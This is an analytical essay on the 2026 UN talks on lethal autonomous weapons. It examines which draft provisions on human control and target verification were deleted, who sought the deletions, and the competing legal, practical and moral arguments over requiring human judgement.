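Turkey's statement also gives paragraph numbers for Friday afternoon, although they come from an automatic transcript, which can get numbers wrong. Legal reviews had moved from paragraph 38 to 37, and the recommendations included paragraph 46(a), whereas Thursday's substantive elements had run to at least paragraph 47. At least two paragraphs had therefore disappeared by then, through deletion or merger. One may have been the old closing paragraph, which Peru had described on Wednesday as applying to the design, development and use of LAWS. Its removal would help explain why Human Rights Watch says that references to design and development are gone. The other was somewhere before the legal reviews paragraph, and the likeliest explanation is that delegates merged two of the paragraphs on the human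 role.

We can learn more about the verification clause from the lettering. On Thursday the rule on mission parameters was item (d), after the chain of command, the legal assessment and the operational limits. On Friday afternoon it was still item (d), although the paragraph number had changed. If delegates had deleted the legal assessment by then without replacing it, the rule would have moved up to (c). So either they deleted the assessment that night, or something still occupied its place in the list.

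### Two lists of deletions

The two published lists of deletions overlap only in part. Human Rights Watch, writing on 7 September, lists references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also lists the narrowing of the legal framework. The *Post*'s list, as NV relays it, includes predictability, reliability and ethics, and adds the requirement for humans to verify targets, which Human Rights Watch does not mention.

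The omission is surprising. On 1 September Human Rights Watch had urged states to keep the measure under which a human can assess compliance with the law, and NV quotes its deputy arms director, Verity Coyle, warning that the changes could let machines make life-and-death decisions "without human control". An organisation so concerned about the human role would probably have noticed if the measure had been removed. The list is short, but it is detailed enough to name explainability and traceability separately.

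A plausible explanation is that negotiators rewrote the measure, perhaps along the lines of the US proposal for an item on assessing the weapon's anticipated effects. This would have kept a separate item in the list, leaving mission parameters at (d). Human Rights Watch might not have counted the change as a deletion, because the list still included an assessment. A diplomat comparing the drafts word by word would have seen that the text no longer mentioned a human assessing the identification and selection of targets, and might have told a reporter that the review of targets had been removed.

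This is conjecture, and other explanations are possible. The deletion may have come on Friday night, after Turkey spoke, and Human Rights Watch may have left it out for brevity. Or the *Post* may have meant the chair's August sentence about what humans "determine", which belonged to a different paragraph. But a rewrite fits the lettering and both lists even if nobody made a mistake. It also fits Asharq Al-Awsat's report that, according to one rights group, the measures to reduce harm to civilians "appeared to have been watered down".

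### Who removed what

The transcripts show that the chair himself removed the old paragraph 34 and that the United States proposed the narrower wording on the governing law. They also show that Israel, China and the United States asked in public to shorten or replace the legal assessment, and that Russia objected to the term "predictability" and the related terms.

Le Poidevin lists India among the states that supported Washington's general position, but on Tuesday India asked to keep the reference to ethical considerations, according to the United Nations transcript. The final report omits that reference.

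Human Rights Watch, writing under its own name, blames several states for diluting the text and names two of them, Russia and the United States. It does not say which state demanded which deletion. The claim that these two delegations removed the human check on targets comes from the *Post*, which relied on three anonymous sources and documents. US involvement is easy to believe, given what the American delegate had asked for on Tuesday. The public evidence of Russian involvement is thinner. The following week, the Russian delegate called human control important but said that states should decide its forms and methods, which is at least consistent with wanting fewer detailed measures in the report.

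The documents could be much stronger evidence than the interviews. A marked-up draft with delegations' names beside their changes would show who asked for each deletion, but two clean versions would show only that the words had been removed. Neither NV nor IANS says what kind of documents the *Post* saw.

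## The case for requiring a human to verify the target

After *The Washington Post* reported the removal of the human check, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned of "more civilian harm, less accountability and a faster slide into riskier, automated warfare", according to NV. All three harms are predictions. The final report was three weeks old and non-binding, and in the remarks NV relays she does not cite any attack that it affected. The removal would cause deaths only if armies behaved worse than they would have under the fuller text, for example because a later treaty copied the weaker version. Her warning about machines deciding without human control also goes further than the final report, which still includes the need for control and human judgement.

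Other reactions were more about the negotiations than the battlefield. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told the *Post* that the United States and Russia could block any significant progress the majority made towards a treaty. Coyle's organisation, Human Rights Watch, had sounded calmer two days after the session. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it criticised the deletions but called what remained a "sufficient foundation" for negotiations.

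Campaigners, the Red Cross and many states had used the reasoning behind Coyle's warning before the September talks, to defend human judgement and control in general. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on which passage the *Post* meant.

### How a match becomes a mistaken strike

The practical argument runs in four steps:

1. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, but the profile only stands in for the facts that make something a lawful target.
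2. A civilian object or a protected person can match the profile.
3. A human who sees the context can notice that the match is misleading.
4. If nobody is in a position to notice, the error becomes a strike.

Under IHL, an object can be a military target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, but a school may become a target only because soldiers are using it as a barracks. A camera can show the school without showing who sleeps there. Appearance is an even less reliable guide to whether a person may be attacked. A soldier who has surrendered is protected but still wears the same uniform. Sri Lanka's delegate listed recognising surrender among the tasks that need human reasoning, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September.

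Some states that wanted a flexible text accepted much of this. Czechia opposed turning the measures on the human role into a mandatory checklist. But according to that morning's United Nations transcript, its delegate said that machines may recognise and classify objects but must not make the legal assessment of when a category of targets may be attacked.

Better recognition software would reduce false matches, but Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, doubt that it can reduce them enough. They argued in Asia Times during the September session that data from armed conflicts are hard to obtain and almost always inadequate for such changeable surroundings. Even if the software identified a target perfectly, a person would still have to judge whether the attack was proportionate.

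South Africa tried to deal with false matches in the characterisation itself, by describing a LAWS as a system that can "positively identify" its targets. Its delegate said this would add certainty and help with accountability, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. But under that characterisation, a weapon that identified its targets badly might have fallen outside the rules altogether.

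Schwarz and Dorsey also cite an attack reported by *The New York Times*. On 6 July a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards the station, and during the approach an AI system chose the exact point to hit, probably some propane tanks. The deaths are an observed harm but weak evidence for requiring a final human check, because people had already chosen the petrol station and an operator watching the video might well have approved the same tanks. The attack also came two months before any wording was removed from the report.

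The third step, that a human will notice the error, is the most open to doubt. A reviewer may have only the same blurred image as the software, or may trust the software too readily. The argument holds only if the reviewer has better information than the weapon and enough time to use it.

Coyle's "faster slide" into automated warfare is harder to trace to a single clause. Schwarz and Dorsey describe one way it could happen. A faulty sensor or a computer error falsely indicates an attack, an autonomous weapon responds, and a crisis becomes a war. Leaders who overestimate their systems might also strike first. A person who had to confirm the target could doubt the alarm and stop the weapon from responding. This is plausible, but Schwarz and Dorsey give no case in which it has happened, and Coyle did not use the word "escalation".

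Supporters also have reason to want an international rule because other countries can't rely for long on a national safeguard that a ministry can drop by memo. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January memo on AI from the US Defense Department apparently dropped the rule that autonomous weapons must allow their operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

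### Someone to answer for the strike

The drafts said that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and hardly anyone objected. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that this principle was not enough, because meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon. A rule that people remain responsible has little effect if no one made a decision for which they could be held responsible.

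Panama's delegate made the same connection in September when she said that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. Sri Lanka's delegate explained that assigning responsibility is legally difficult because criminal liability for war crimes depends on what the accused intended and knew.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy air-defence radars and it hits a civilian weather radar. The commander did not intend this or know it would happen. The manufacturer did not choose the target, and nobody can put the software on trial. If an operator had been required to verify the target, investigators could at least ask what the operator saw and why that seemed enough.

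This argument is weaker than it first appears, because some responsibility would remain without the requirement. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a commander who launches a weapon recklessly may be answerable for the launch. The United Kingdom's delegate also insisted that the human, never the system, is the accountable agent under IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, but he supported the looser phrase "control and human judgement". Accountability therefore requires a real human decision, though not necessarily one just before the strike. The case for a later decision grows stronger the longer a weapon operates alone, because the commander can more easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the result.

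A human check can also be a formality. In the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh warned that involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria's delegate did not want the text to permit "nominal or ineffective" involvement. An operator who has two seconds to approve each of several hundred matches would be formally responsible, which would be unfair to the operator and do little to protect the people in the line of fire.

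### The objection to machines deciding to kill

Many supporters would want a human decision even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines with the power to take lives without human control "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to the US station WZDM. Panama spoke of a dangerous moral red line. The Holy See's delegate quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person".

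On this view, a killing is wrong if no human has first recognised the victim as a person and judged that the killing was justified. Software that compares a shape with a profile does neither. Stop Killer Robots' *79th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2024) describes the result as "the reduction of people to data points", referring to reports of Israel's military AI tools in Gaza, which suggest targets to people. So a human who only passes on the machine's choice does not satisfy the moral demand.

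Soldiers have long killed people they never saw. An artillery crew, for example, does not recognise anyone as a person before it fires. Supporters can reply that somebody chose to use force in that place at that moment, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a small area for ten minutes has made a rather similar choice. The moral difference may be one of degree, which makes it hard to draw a legal line between them.

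The moral argument also supports restrictions beyond verification. It applies most strongly to weapons that target people and poorly to one that destroys an unmanned radar. The Holy See accordingly asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings and on those whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. This ban would prohibit far more than any verification requirement.

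### Why the Red Cross also wants limits on targets

The ICRC made similar proposals, mainly on legal grounds. Its delegate told the September session that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. To achieve this, according to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC proposed a "layered response" in which states would rule out the systems that are hardest to control and restrict the rest.

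Limits on targets are necessary because a human judgement can be correct when made but wrong by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus. Suppose a commander knows that a bus is carrying soldiers to the front, which makes it a lawful target for the moment. The commander enters its description and launches a weapon to search the road. The soldiers get off, the driver returns to the ordinary route, and an hour later the weapon finds the bus full of commuters. The strike kills civilians even though the commander's judgement was correct at launch and the sensor worked properly.

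An army can prevent this by having someone look again just before the strike, or by keeping autonomous weapons away from objects whose status changes so easily. The ICRC would do the latter by restricting LAWS to objects that are military by nature. In its August working paper, it claims only a "significantly lower" risk for such targets, since a tank may still be standing beside a house when the weapon reaches it. The ICRC therefore wanted this restriction in addition to human judgement. Under the restriction, armies would have to give up autonomous attacks on targets such as bridges and requisitioned trucks.

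A soldier's status as a lawful target is less stable than a tank's, because a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds. The ICRC therefore proposed banning LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The weapons might also violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

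Two further reasons concern risks away from the battlefield. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons. The ICRC bases this concern on experience with other weapons, but it remains a forecast for autonomous ones.

The ICRC considered the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and did not make either addition a condition for adopting it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch likewise told the session that a ban on targeting people could wait for the negotiations. For September, both organisations prioritised keeping the existing measures on the human role.

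### Control without approval of every strike

Most supporters do not ask for human approval of every strike, which would make autonomous missile defences useless. Stop Killer Robots said the level of judgement and control should always be the same, "which is to say sufficient", while the measures for achieving it may vary. Austria agreed that direct control need not be constant, but its delegate could not accept any wording that implied a single prior authorisation was enough. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, she described a loop in which a person judges the situation, decides what control it requires, and may then judge again. Austria also wanted the text to name the presence of civilians as a factor.

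Under this position, someone who does not look at each target cannot catch every misleading match, so they have to make such matches unlikely. They can choose an area without civilians, keep the mission short, limit the weapon to military hardware and stop it if the situation changes. Human verification is one safeguard among several and matters most when the others are weak, so someone would need to check the bus again before a strike but might not need to check a warship on the open sea.

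Human Rights Watch (2025) asked for more than this in an earlier consultation. It agreed that absolute human control is not required, but said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". A kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it, and settings chosen in advance become less effective the earlier they are chosen. Its example was proportionality, which the user has to assess at the time of a specific attack in a rapidly changing environment. To do that, the user would have to know that the attack was about to happen, which comes close to approving it. Human Rights Watch did not reconcile this with its view that absolute control is not required, and it complained that the terms "direct" and "indirect" control were unclear.

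Human Rights Watch partly answers the problem of speed in its later work on decision-support systems, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Applied to autonomous weapons, this argument would distinguish missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace, from an attack that the army could have delayed by a few minutes.

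Human Rights Watch was also sceptical of looser human control in remote places. States that acquired cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, repeatedly used them in cities and towns, although supporters had said that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert. The organisation therefore wanted states to ask whether people can exercise enough control in a given setting, and to keep the weapon out of it if they can't, rather than let the setting determine how much control is enough.

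## The case against writing the requirement in

The United States, Russia, Israel, Turkey and Singapore accepted that people have a role in the use of autonomous weapons. Turkey's delegate said her government was "in full agreement" with human control as a matter of policy, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 1 September. The five states resisted wording that would specify when and how a person must decide, or that would present such a decision as an existing legal requirement.

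Opponents' arguments about machine speed and the meaning of autonomy are strong against the verification clause as the press described it, with a human approving each target. The drafts required only an assessment of legal obligations, and opponents had to rely on narrower legal objections to that.

### Approval of each target and the meaning of autonomy

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), by definition, does not wait for a person between selecting a target and engaging it. Requiring a person to approve each target would therefore in effect ban LAWS, even if supporters called the requirement a condition for lawful use. A government that rejects a ban has good reason to reject the requirement too.

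Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, its delegate said the proposal seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts "the very notion of autonomy".

Israel found the same implication in the older phrase "human judgement and control". Its delegate acknowledged that other readings were possible, but said that joining the two words "strongly invites" people to think of continuous human supervision. The new order, "control and human judgement", applies "human" only to judgement, so some of the control can be automatic. The United States defended this as the ordinary meaning of "control", since weapons have contained automated controls for decades. For example, an engineer decides how long a weapon may stay active, and a self-destruct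 timer enforces that limit without further human action.

Pakistan replied that control measures are as human as judgements, because people set the target profile, limit the area and duration, and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". Its delegate warned that if the text attached "human" only to judgement, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Peru also rejected any wording under which the system itself would exercise control.

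Norway answered Singapore more directly. Its delegate read the Irish text to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. That could be once, before launch, or again when the situation changes, but it need not be all the time. This is a fair reading, because Ireland's proposal expressly ruled out any requirement of constant direct control. The argument from the meaning of autonomy defeats a rule that a person must approve each target, but a weapon can still be autonomous if a person assesses the legal obligations before launch.

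### Seconds to act and broken radio links

Air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, is the best practical example against requiring human approval for each target. Czechia added to Singapore's argument that a system facing many incoming threats may have to carry out far more engagements than usual in a very short time.

Suppose 20 missiles are due to reach a ship within a minute. An operator who had to approve each interception would have three seconds per missile, enough to press a button but hardly enough to check anything. Requiring approval would therefore either let some missiles through or make the check a formality. Supporters of human control, including Bangladesh and Nigeria, also object to such formalities.

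If a weapon needs human approval for every target, an enemy can disable it by jamming its radio link. Worry about jamming led Turkey to seek a looser rule on mission parameters, though it did not discuss approval for each target. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate proposed letting a person authorise the later use of a modified system instead of authorising every modification in advance.

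Turkey returned to the subject on 4 September. According to that day's UN transcript, its delegate said the rule on mission parameters did not exclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a human had already authorised. Turkey could thus accept the rule as long as an army could give its permission in advance and in general terms.

Finland, which was willing to accept the chair's package, also argued that autonomy could preserve a last chance to avoid a mistake, because a weapon's onboard software might still be able to abort an attack after people no longer can. The software would have to recognise a reason to stop, such as a civilian entering the area, and critics doubt that it can do so reliably.

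The Red Cross's distinction between controlling a weapon and controlling its effects answers the argument about speed. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate derived the distinction from existing rules that require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The ship's crew could meet this standard without approving each interception, by deciding when to activate the defence, which part of the sky it covers and what kinds of object it may hit.

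The delegate also pointed out that the draft measures required little. They set no maximum area or duration, and two required only that users "can" limit the effects or deactivate the weapon. In the ICRC's view, armed forces already take such measures with existing autonomous weapons.

Speed is therefore a good reason for an exception or for limiting a rule to what is feasible. The United States asked for such a limit, and its delegate said that stopping or neutralising a weapon is sometimes not feasible. But speed is a weak reason to leave out a human check on a loitering munition that circles for hours before attacking a target that is not about to attack anyone.

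### Judgement in design, planning and activation

Israel, Czechia, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that people can exercise judgement long before an attack. Designers decide what a weapon can recognise, lawyers review it, testers find out where it fails, and commanders decide where and when to use it. Czechia's delegate said that judgement "need not be exercised only immediately prior to each individual engagement". The British delegate warned that a text focused on responsibility at one point in the life cycle could miss the other systems of governance that keep armed forces within the law.

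One argument for judging early is that a lawyer reviewing a target profile may have weeks to find out which civilian objects resemble it, whereas an operator may have seconds and a poor image. The later judgement can, however, use current information. Sari adds that nobody can check individual targets before activation if the weapon has yet to find them.

Israel took the argument furthest. It wanted the central paragraph to state the legal outcome and leave out how people reach it. The chair's text required human beings to "determine" that the use will comply with IHL. Israel proposed replacing this condition with "provided that the use of [LAWS] will comply with applicable IHL". Human beings would still exercise control, directly or indirectly, but nobody would expressly have to determine beforehand that the attack will be lawful.

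The American position was more detailed. Although the US delegation rejected a specific finding of legality for each use, it agreed in its morning statement that human beings must use judgement to work out what the law requires and must give effect to that judgement, directly or indirectly. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, it named three measures that it considers always necessary under the rules on attacks:

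- a responsible chain of human command and control through which armed forces apply the rules;
- an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage;
- measures that limit harm to civilians.

Feasibility would affect how thoroughly people carry these out, for example how long they can spend on an assessment, but would not excuse omitting any of them. The United States even asked for stronger language than the chair's on one point. It thought that saying people "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak, because the law requires them to.

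But the delegate insisted that the assessment in the second measure was "not one of legal obligation". A commander assessing effects might conclude that an attack will probably kill two civilians. A commander assessing legal obligations would also have to consider whether two deaths are excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States objected to listing the legal conclusion as a separate measure, but it did not deny that a commander has to consider proportionality, since that was among the rules it wanted the text to cite. The practical difference may be small for a commander acting in good faith, but it could matter more to an investigator, because a record of expected casualties does not show that anyone considered whether they were acceptable.

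Switzerland, New Zealand and Ireland thought an early judgement was not enough by itself. The Swiss delegate said people must also implement the measures their assessment calls for, so that the assessment has a practical effect on the weapon. New Zealand worried that a state could satisfy the chair's sentence just by finding that the use would be lawful. It suggested "will be carried out in compliance", to connect the finding with what happens afterwards. Ireland said that the longer a weapon operates alone, the less an earlier decision means.

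The United States responded to Ireland's concern by drafting an additional measure that people would take steps "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. Pakistan's delegate had said earlier that afternoon that the two sides were closer than they seemed, because both wanted people to give effect to their judgements. In his view, they differed over whether a commander who acts carefully has done enough or must also be able to restrain the weapon. The United States moved some way towards requiring that ability with its new measure, but only where feasible.

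### Whether human control is a legal standard

Turkey stated the legal objection most clearly. Customary international law binds states even without a treaty, but a customary rule exists only if states consistently follow it and believe the law obliges them to. Turkey's delegate argued that practice with autonomous weapons is still forming, so no independent rule of human control exists yet. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States welcomed this point and said that control and human judgement "are not and should not be legal rules or standards".

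On this view, human control is one way to meet the law's requirement that attackers distinguish soldiers from civilians. If the text made human control a separate rule, an army could break it with an attack that harmed no civilians and met every existing requirement. Australia took a similar position and could not support wording that made the listed measures compulsory in all circumstances, so the objection extended beyond the two governments that the press blames for the deletions.

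Even in a non-binding report, agreed wording can outlast the meeting that produced it, and lawyers may later cite it as evidence of what states believe the law to be. Turkey tried to guard against that on 4 September, when its delegate put on record that accepting the report was not an admission that its formulations reflect settled customary law. She added that "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks.

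The United States also argued that states have different treaty obligations and carry them out differently, so it preferred a longer list of measures from which each state could choose. If the group insisted on measures that every state must always take, the United States wanted them tied closely to the rules on attacks.

Several delegations thought they could meet the legal objection without giving up the requirement. Egypt recalled a sentence it had proposed in March, which began with the aim of complying with IHL and then required human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. Egypt's delegate argued that nobody should read the sentence as creating an independent rule, because it starts from existing law. Denmark agreed that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but its delegate said that using an autonomous weapon in compliance with existing rules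 always requires some human involvement.

Ukraine, although itself at war, opposed removing the description of control. Its delegate warned that certain actors could exploit the lack of a definition to act against the letter and spirit of IHL. He also pointed out that the idea of a human weighing an attack's anticipated effects was not new. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied the standard of a reasonable military commander, under which a court asks what such a commander would have decided with the information available.

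Of the objections, the one about legal status is the most relevant to the provision that delegates probably altered, which concerned a human assessing legal obligations. It is a reason to word the text carefully and clearly separate law from good practice, but a much weaker reason to leave the requirement out, since a non-binding report can recommend good practice without claiming that the law requires it. The December draft did this by using "should".

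### Russia's case for national discretion

Russia opposes new restrictions because it holds that international law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence. Its delegate said so at the preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia would leave the forms and methods of human control to each state.

The delegate also said that autonomous weapons already have major advantages and can significantly reduce negative effects from the standpoint of IHL. If machines make fewer mistakes than people, a compulsory human check could lead to more civilian deaths. But the delegate gave no examples or figures, and the argument depends on how accurate machines and people are in practice. Even if machines are more accurate, a human check might still catch some of their errors.

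Austria's delegate spoke soon afterwards and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each state could choose its own method of human control, Russia could describe almost any arrangement as its method, and other governments would have no agreed minimum to judge it against. Russia's position would still suit states whose weapons and military organisation differ widely, and it is close to the American preference for a list of options.

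A more general objection to arms control is that rules restrain only those who obey them. If one army waits for a person to approve each target and its enemy does not, the first army's weapons will be slower. Delegations hardly used this argument in the public debate on 1 September. It is a serious objection to a check that adds seconds in combat, but a much weaker one to a legal assessment before launch, which need not slow the weapon.

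Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business and technology site, reports a Red Cross disarmament adviser's reply that international conventions work by setting norms, and that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions made even states that had not joined reluctant to break those norms. A weakness in the comparison is that investigators can identify a landmine by looking at it but cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person reviewed its target.

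### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The American position in Geneva can be compared with the Pentagon's own policy, which does not require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate.

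The directive uses the word "verification" in an engineering sense. Developers must verify that the hardware and software work as intended and test the weapon under realistic conditions. The *Post* may have added to the confusion in press accounts by comparing the deleted passages with this directive, because a reader could easily mistake a requirement to verify the system for one to verify its targets.

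Several other parts of the directive resemble the Geneva drafts. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Systems that use AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include reliability and traceability. Both terms disappeared from the final report.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive exempts from this requirement certain human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Pentagon handled air defence with a narrow exception and kept its general rule on human judgement. This weakens the argument that missile defence is an obstacle to any international rule.

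This does not make the US delegation inconsistent, because a government can require something of its own forces as policy and still deny that international law demands it. The department can also rewrite its directive on its own, whereas an agreed international text is harder to change.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline close to the last Geneva session. American negotiators were therefore discussing human judgement in Geneva while their own rule on it was under review. The review would be a practical reason to avoid detailed commitments, though no US statement in the public debate gave it as one. It is unclear whether a new version has appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report from early November, says that the Pentagon had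 set up its own working group on autonomous weapons and that Washington largely favours leaving each state to impose controls in line with IHL.

### Stated reasons and suspected motives

The reasons governments gave in Geneva were about law and feasibility, but outside commentators suspect military self-interest. Huxiu's commentator writes that the United States does not want human review of every item to slow its AI-assisted military decisions. The commentator also writes that Russia relies heavily on drones and loitering munitions in Ukraine and does not want international rules to restrict their development.

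Both motives are plausible, but the commentator cites no official or document that confirms them. He also assumes that the deleted provision required a person to confirm each target, but the drafts up to 3 September did not require this. A state's interest in avoiding a rule does not make its argument wrong. Singapore may well want effective air defences, but an operator would still have only seconds to act.

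Turkey was unusually open about its interests. According to the United Nations transcript, it said on 4 September that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share source code or training data.

The final wording is a partial test of whether the United States' legal objection explains the change. If negotiators replaced the legal assessment with an assessment of anticipated effects, the result would match the American delegation's public request and the reasons it gave. If they removed the assessment altogether, the legal objection would not explain the removal, because the delegation had said that some assessment is always necessary.

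## The case for accepting a weaker text

Many governments, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, wanted stronger wording on the human role but still joined consensus on the final report. They thought a text accepted by the military powers was worth having, and they expected to recover the lost wording, including the human check, in treaty negotiations.

### Settling for Thursday's draft

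These states were already arguing for compromise on 3 September, before the reported deletions. Portugal's delegate said the optimal is the enemy of the good, and that delegations could be flexible because they were not writing a treaty. France thought states could refine parts of the text in later work. South Korea's delegate had heard all week that the group was almost there, and said it had now arrived. The British delegate found the new draft clearer and more concise, and expected much of it to prompt discussion among lawyers and engineers elsewhere.

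Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone" and set three tests for it, according to the United Nations transcript. The text had to be legally sound, keep the two tiers of prohibitions and regulations, and give states a robust enough basis for the next phase. The US delegate adopted the same tests later in the meeting but saw legal soundness as the main work still to do, whereas Switzerland expected only technical adjustments.

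When the draft still contained most of the wording on the human role, Austria called it a minimum basis, and Brazil said that wholesale deletions or further dilution would be "untenable". The deletions followed, and both countries joined consensus less than two days later. They may have judged correctly that the alternative was no report. But the United States and Russia could see that what other delegations called a minimum was open to negotiation.

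### Defending the result

On 8 September the chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting as a "monumental result". He acknowledged that every delegation had made difficult concessions, but said that "this is not a loss" and that the work would continue from a stronger position than ever. The United Kingdom wanted to preserve the consensus itself. Germany's delegate, who had looked at the text again after a few nights' rest, called it excellent given the many ways the process could have been derailed. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below expectations but called the common understandings "no minor feat".

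China and Russia also welcomed the report. Both have now accepted a text under which control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law. However, neither committed to binding rules. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and China asked only for a next mandate that everyone could accept.

Singapore's delegate called a legally binding instrument the gold standard, but said that one without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons would hardly be effective. If a strict rule on human checks bound Panama and Austria but not the United States or Russia, two of the leading developers would be free to ignore it.

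This argument holds only if agreeing to the text changes what the powers do. The September report is non-binding, and Turkey had stated for the record that it creates no new obligations. The report's value depends largely on how states build on it.

Supporters of the compromise expected to build a treaty. Norway's delegate said states could and should settle the outstanding issues in the negotiations themselves. Switzerland wanted the removed elements to stay under consideration, and Ireland said most parties still regarded the June draft as relevant. The Red Cross called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly restated general principles and gave little operational guidance, but its delegate also said the report was "far from a dead end".

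Norway and Austria disagreed about why the wording was removed. Norway said some measures had not reached "sufficient maturity in time", whereas Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. If Norway was right, more meetings could bring the measures back. But if the United States and Russia objected to them in principle, more time would help only if those governments changed their minds.

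Norway's delegate also said the final text no longer required human authorisation for material changes to a weapon's "mission and target parameters". Turkey had still referred to this rule on Friday afternoon, so delegates must have removed it that night. France also listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. No delegation at the meeting named human assessment of legal obligations as a loss, although Panama regretted the absence of some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The rule on mission parameters is therefore more likely to be the provision the *Post* described than the drafts alone suggest, but it did not require a human to verify each target.

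### The risk that the weak text becomes the ceiling

A youth group on humanitarian law urged the same meeting to treat the consensus as a starting point and not as "the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript. The September wording could become a ceiling because the parties decide by consensus. Once everyone has accepted that wording, a state that wants the stronger version back has to persuade every other party, including those that removed it, and opponents can point to the text already agreed.

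The report offers some protection against this by recommending that the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". No party has formally promised to stop at the September wording, but the recommendation does not oblige anyone to reopen it. The US delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. His examples of unfinished work included how existing IHL applies and when states should review modified weapons, but not the human role.

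Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand did not want another round of the same talks. Austria's delegate said a further mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues left open in the last week. Panama doubted that a group without a negotiating mandate was worth the cost, and proposed limiting any such group to five days of meetings. For these governments, accepting the weak text made sense only if negotiations followed.

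India wanted the group to continue deliberating and to give states a place to compare how they apply the agreed elements. The United States proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could show how armies use human judgement, but no state would have to change its practice.

### The number of states supporting negotiations

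In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By early September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 members.

The latest count, from halfway through the Review Conference in November, is 98 states (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. The earlier counts covered readiness to negotiate, in some cases from a particular text, so part of the rise from 76 may reflect a broader question. The majority was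 still growing after the September deletions, however, which suggests that the weak report had not reduced support for a treaty.

### A treaty outside the convention

The majority could also negotiate without the states that object. Governments did this for landmines, which the CCW had restricted but not banned, and for cluster munitions, after the 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. The resulting treaties of 1997 and 2008 are much stricter than anything the CCW had produced on those weapons. After the 2021 Review Conference failed, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, published a campaign press release comparing the deadlock over autonomous weapons to the conditions that led to those treaties.

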